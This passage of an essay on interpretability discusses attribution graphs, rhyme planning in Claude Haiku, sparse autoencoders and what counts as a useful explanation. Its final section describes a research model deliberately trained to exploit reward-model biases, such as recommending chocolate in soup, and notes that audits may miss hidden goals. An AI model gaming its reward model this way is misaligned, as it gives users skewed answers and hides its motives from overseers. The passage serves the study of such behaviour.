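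Lindsey and colleagues had already made a case for working from the bottom up. Researchers can often test a hypothesis with simple tools, but finding the hypothesis may be the hardest part. In their best example, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss it.

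People who look only for properties they already have in mind would probably not have checked whether a model plans a rhyme at the end of the previous line. For the same reason, they might miss a dangerous mechanism that nobody has thought of. The graphs could miss it too. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no hidden goals in a model would be only weak evidence that it had none, since their method might well have missed the relevant part.

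### Judging an account by its uses

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, until then their main approach. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the results had disappointed the researchers, and in one test sparse autoencoders detected harmful intent in users' messages less well than a simple baseline did. The company's interpretability team has since adopted a pragmatic standard, judging an explanation of a model by what it lets people do.

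The standard has clear advantages. It allows a fair comparison with simpler methods, lets researchers find out early that an idea does not work, and doesn't require them to decide which of several accounts that pass the same tests is right. It also fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the precision an account needs depends on its purpose.

Something can be useful for a task without being an explanation. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Similarly, a program that detects harmful requests may work very well even though nobody knows what it responds to. An explanation can also have no practical use. Hardly anyone needs to know how a small model closes quotation marks, but the account of the 12 nodes involved explains how it does so.

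A defender of the pragmatic standard could ask for more than success at one task. Woodward requires that an explanation let someone say what would have happened if things had been different, and a person who can say that can usually do many things, including some that nobody planned for. The account of the bracket counter meets this stricter standard because it led to inputs that fooled the model and to a prediction about ordinary models, whereas a detector that works only on the kind of message it was built for does not. Usefulness is therefore good evidence of an explanation when it extends to many unforeseen purposes, but weak evidence when it is limited to one chosen purpose.

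In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to give answers that suit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favors chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables".

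The researchers found something to adjust and the answer improved, which is enough to pass a narrow pragmatic test. The attribution graph suggests that most of the support for "Chocolate" came directly from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, and that the path through the bias features was weak. Training had apparently built chocolate into the model's response to any recipe. Someone who knew only that the adjustment worked could have corrected the answer while wrongly concluding that the model said "Chocolate" mainly to please a reward model.
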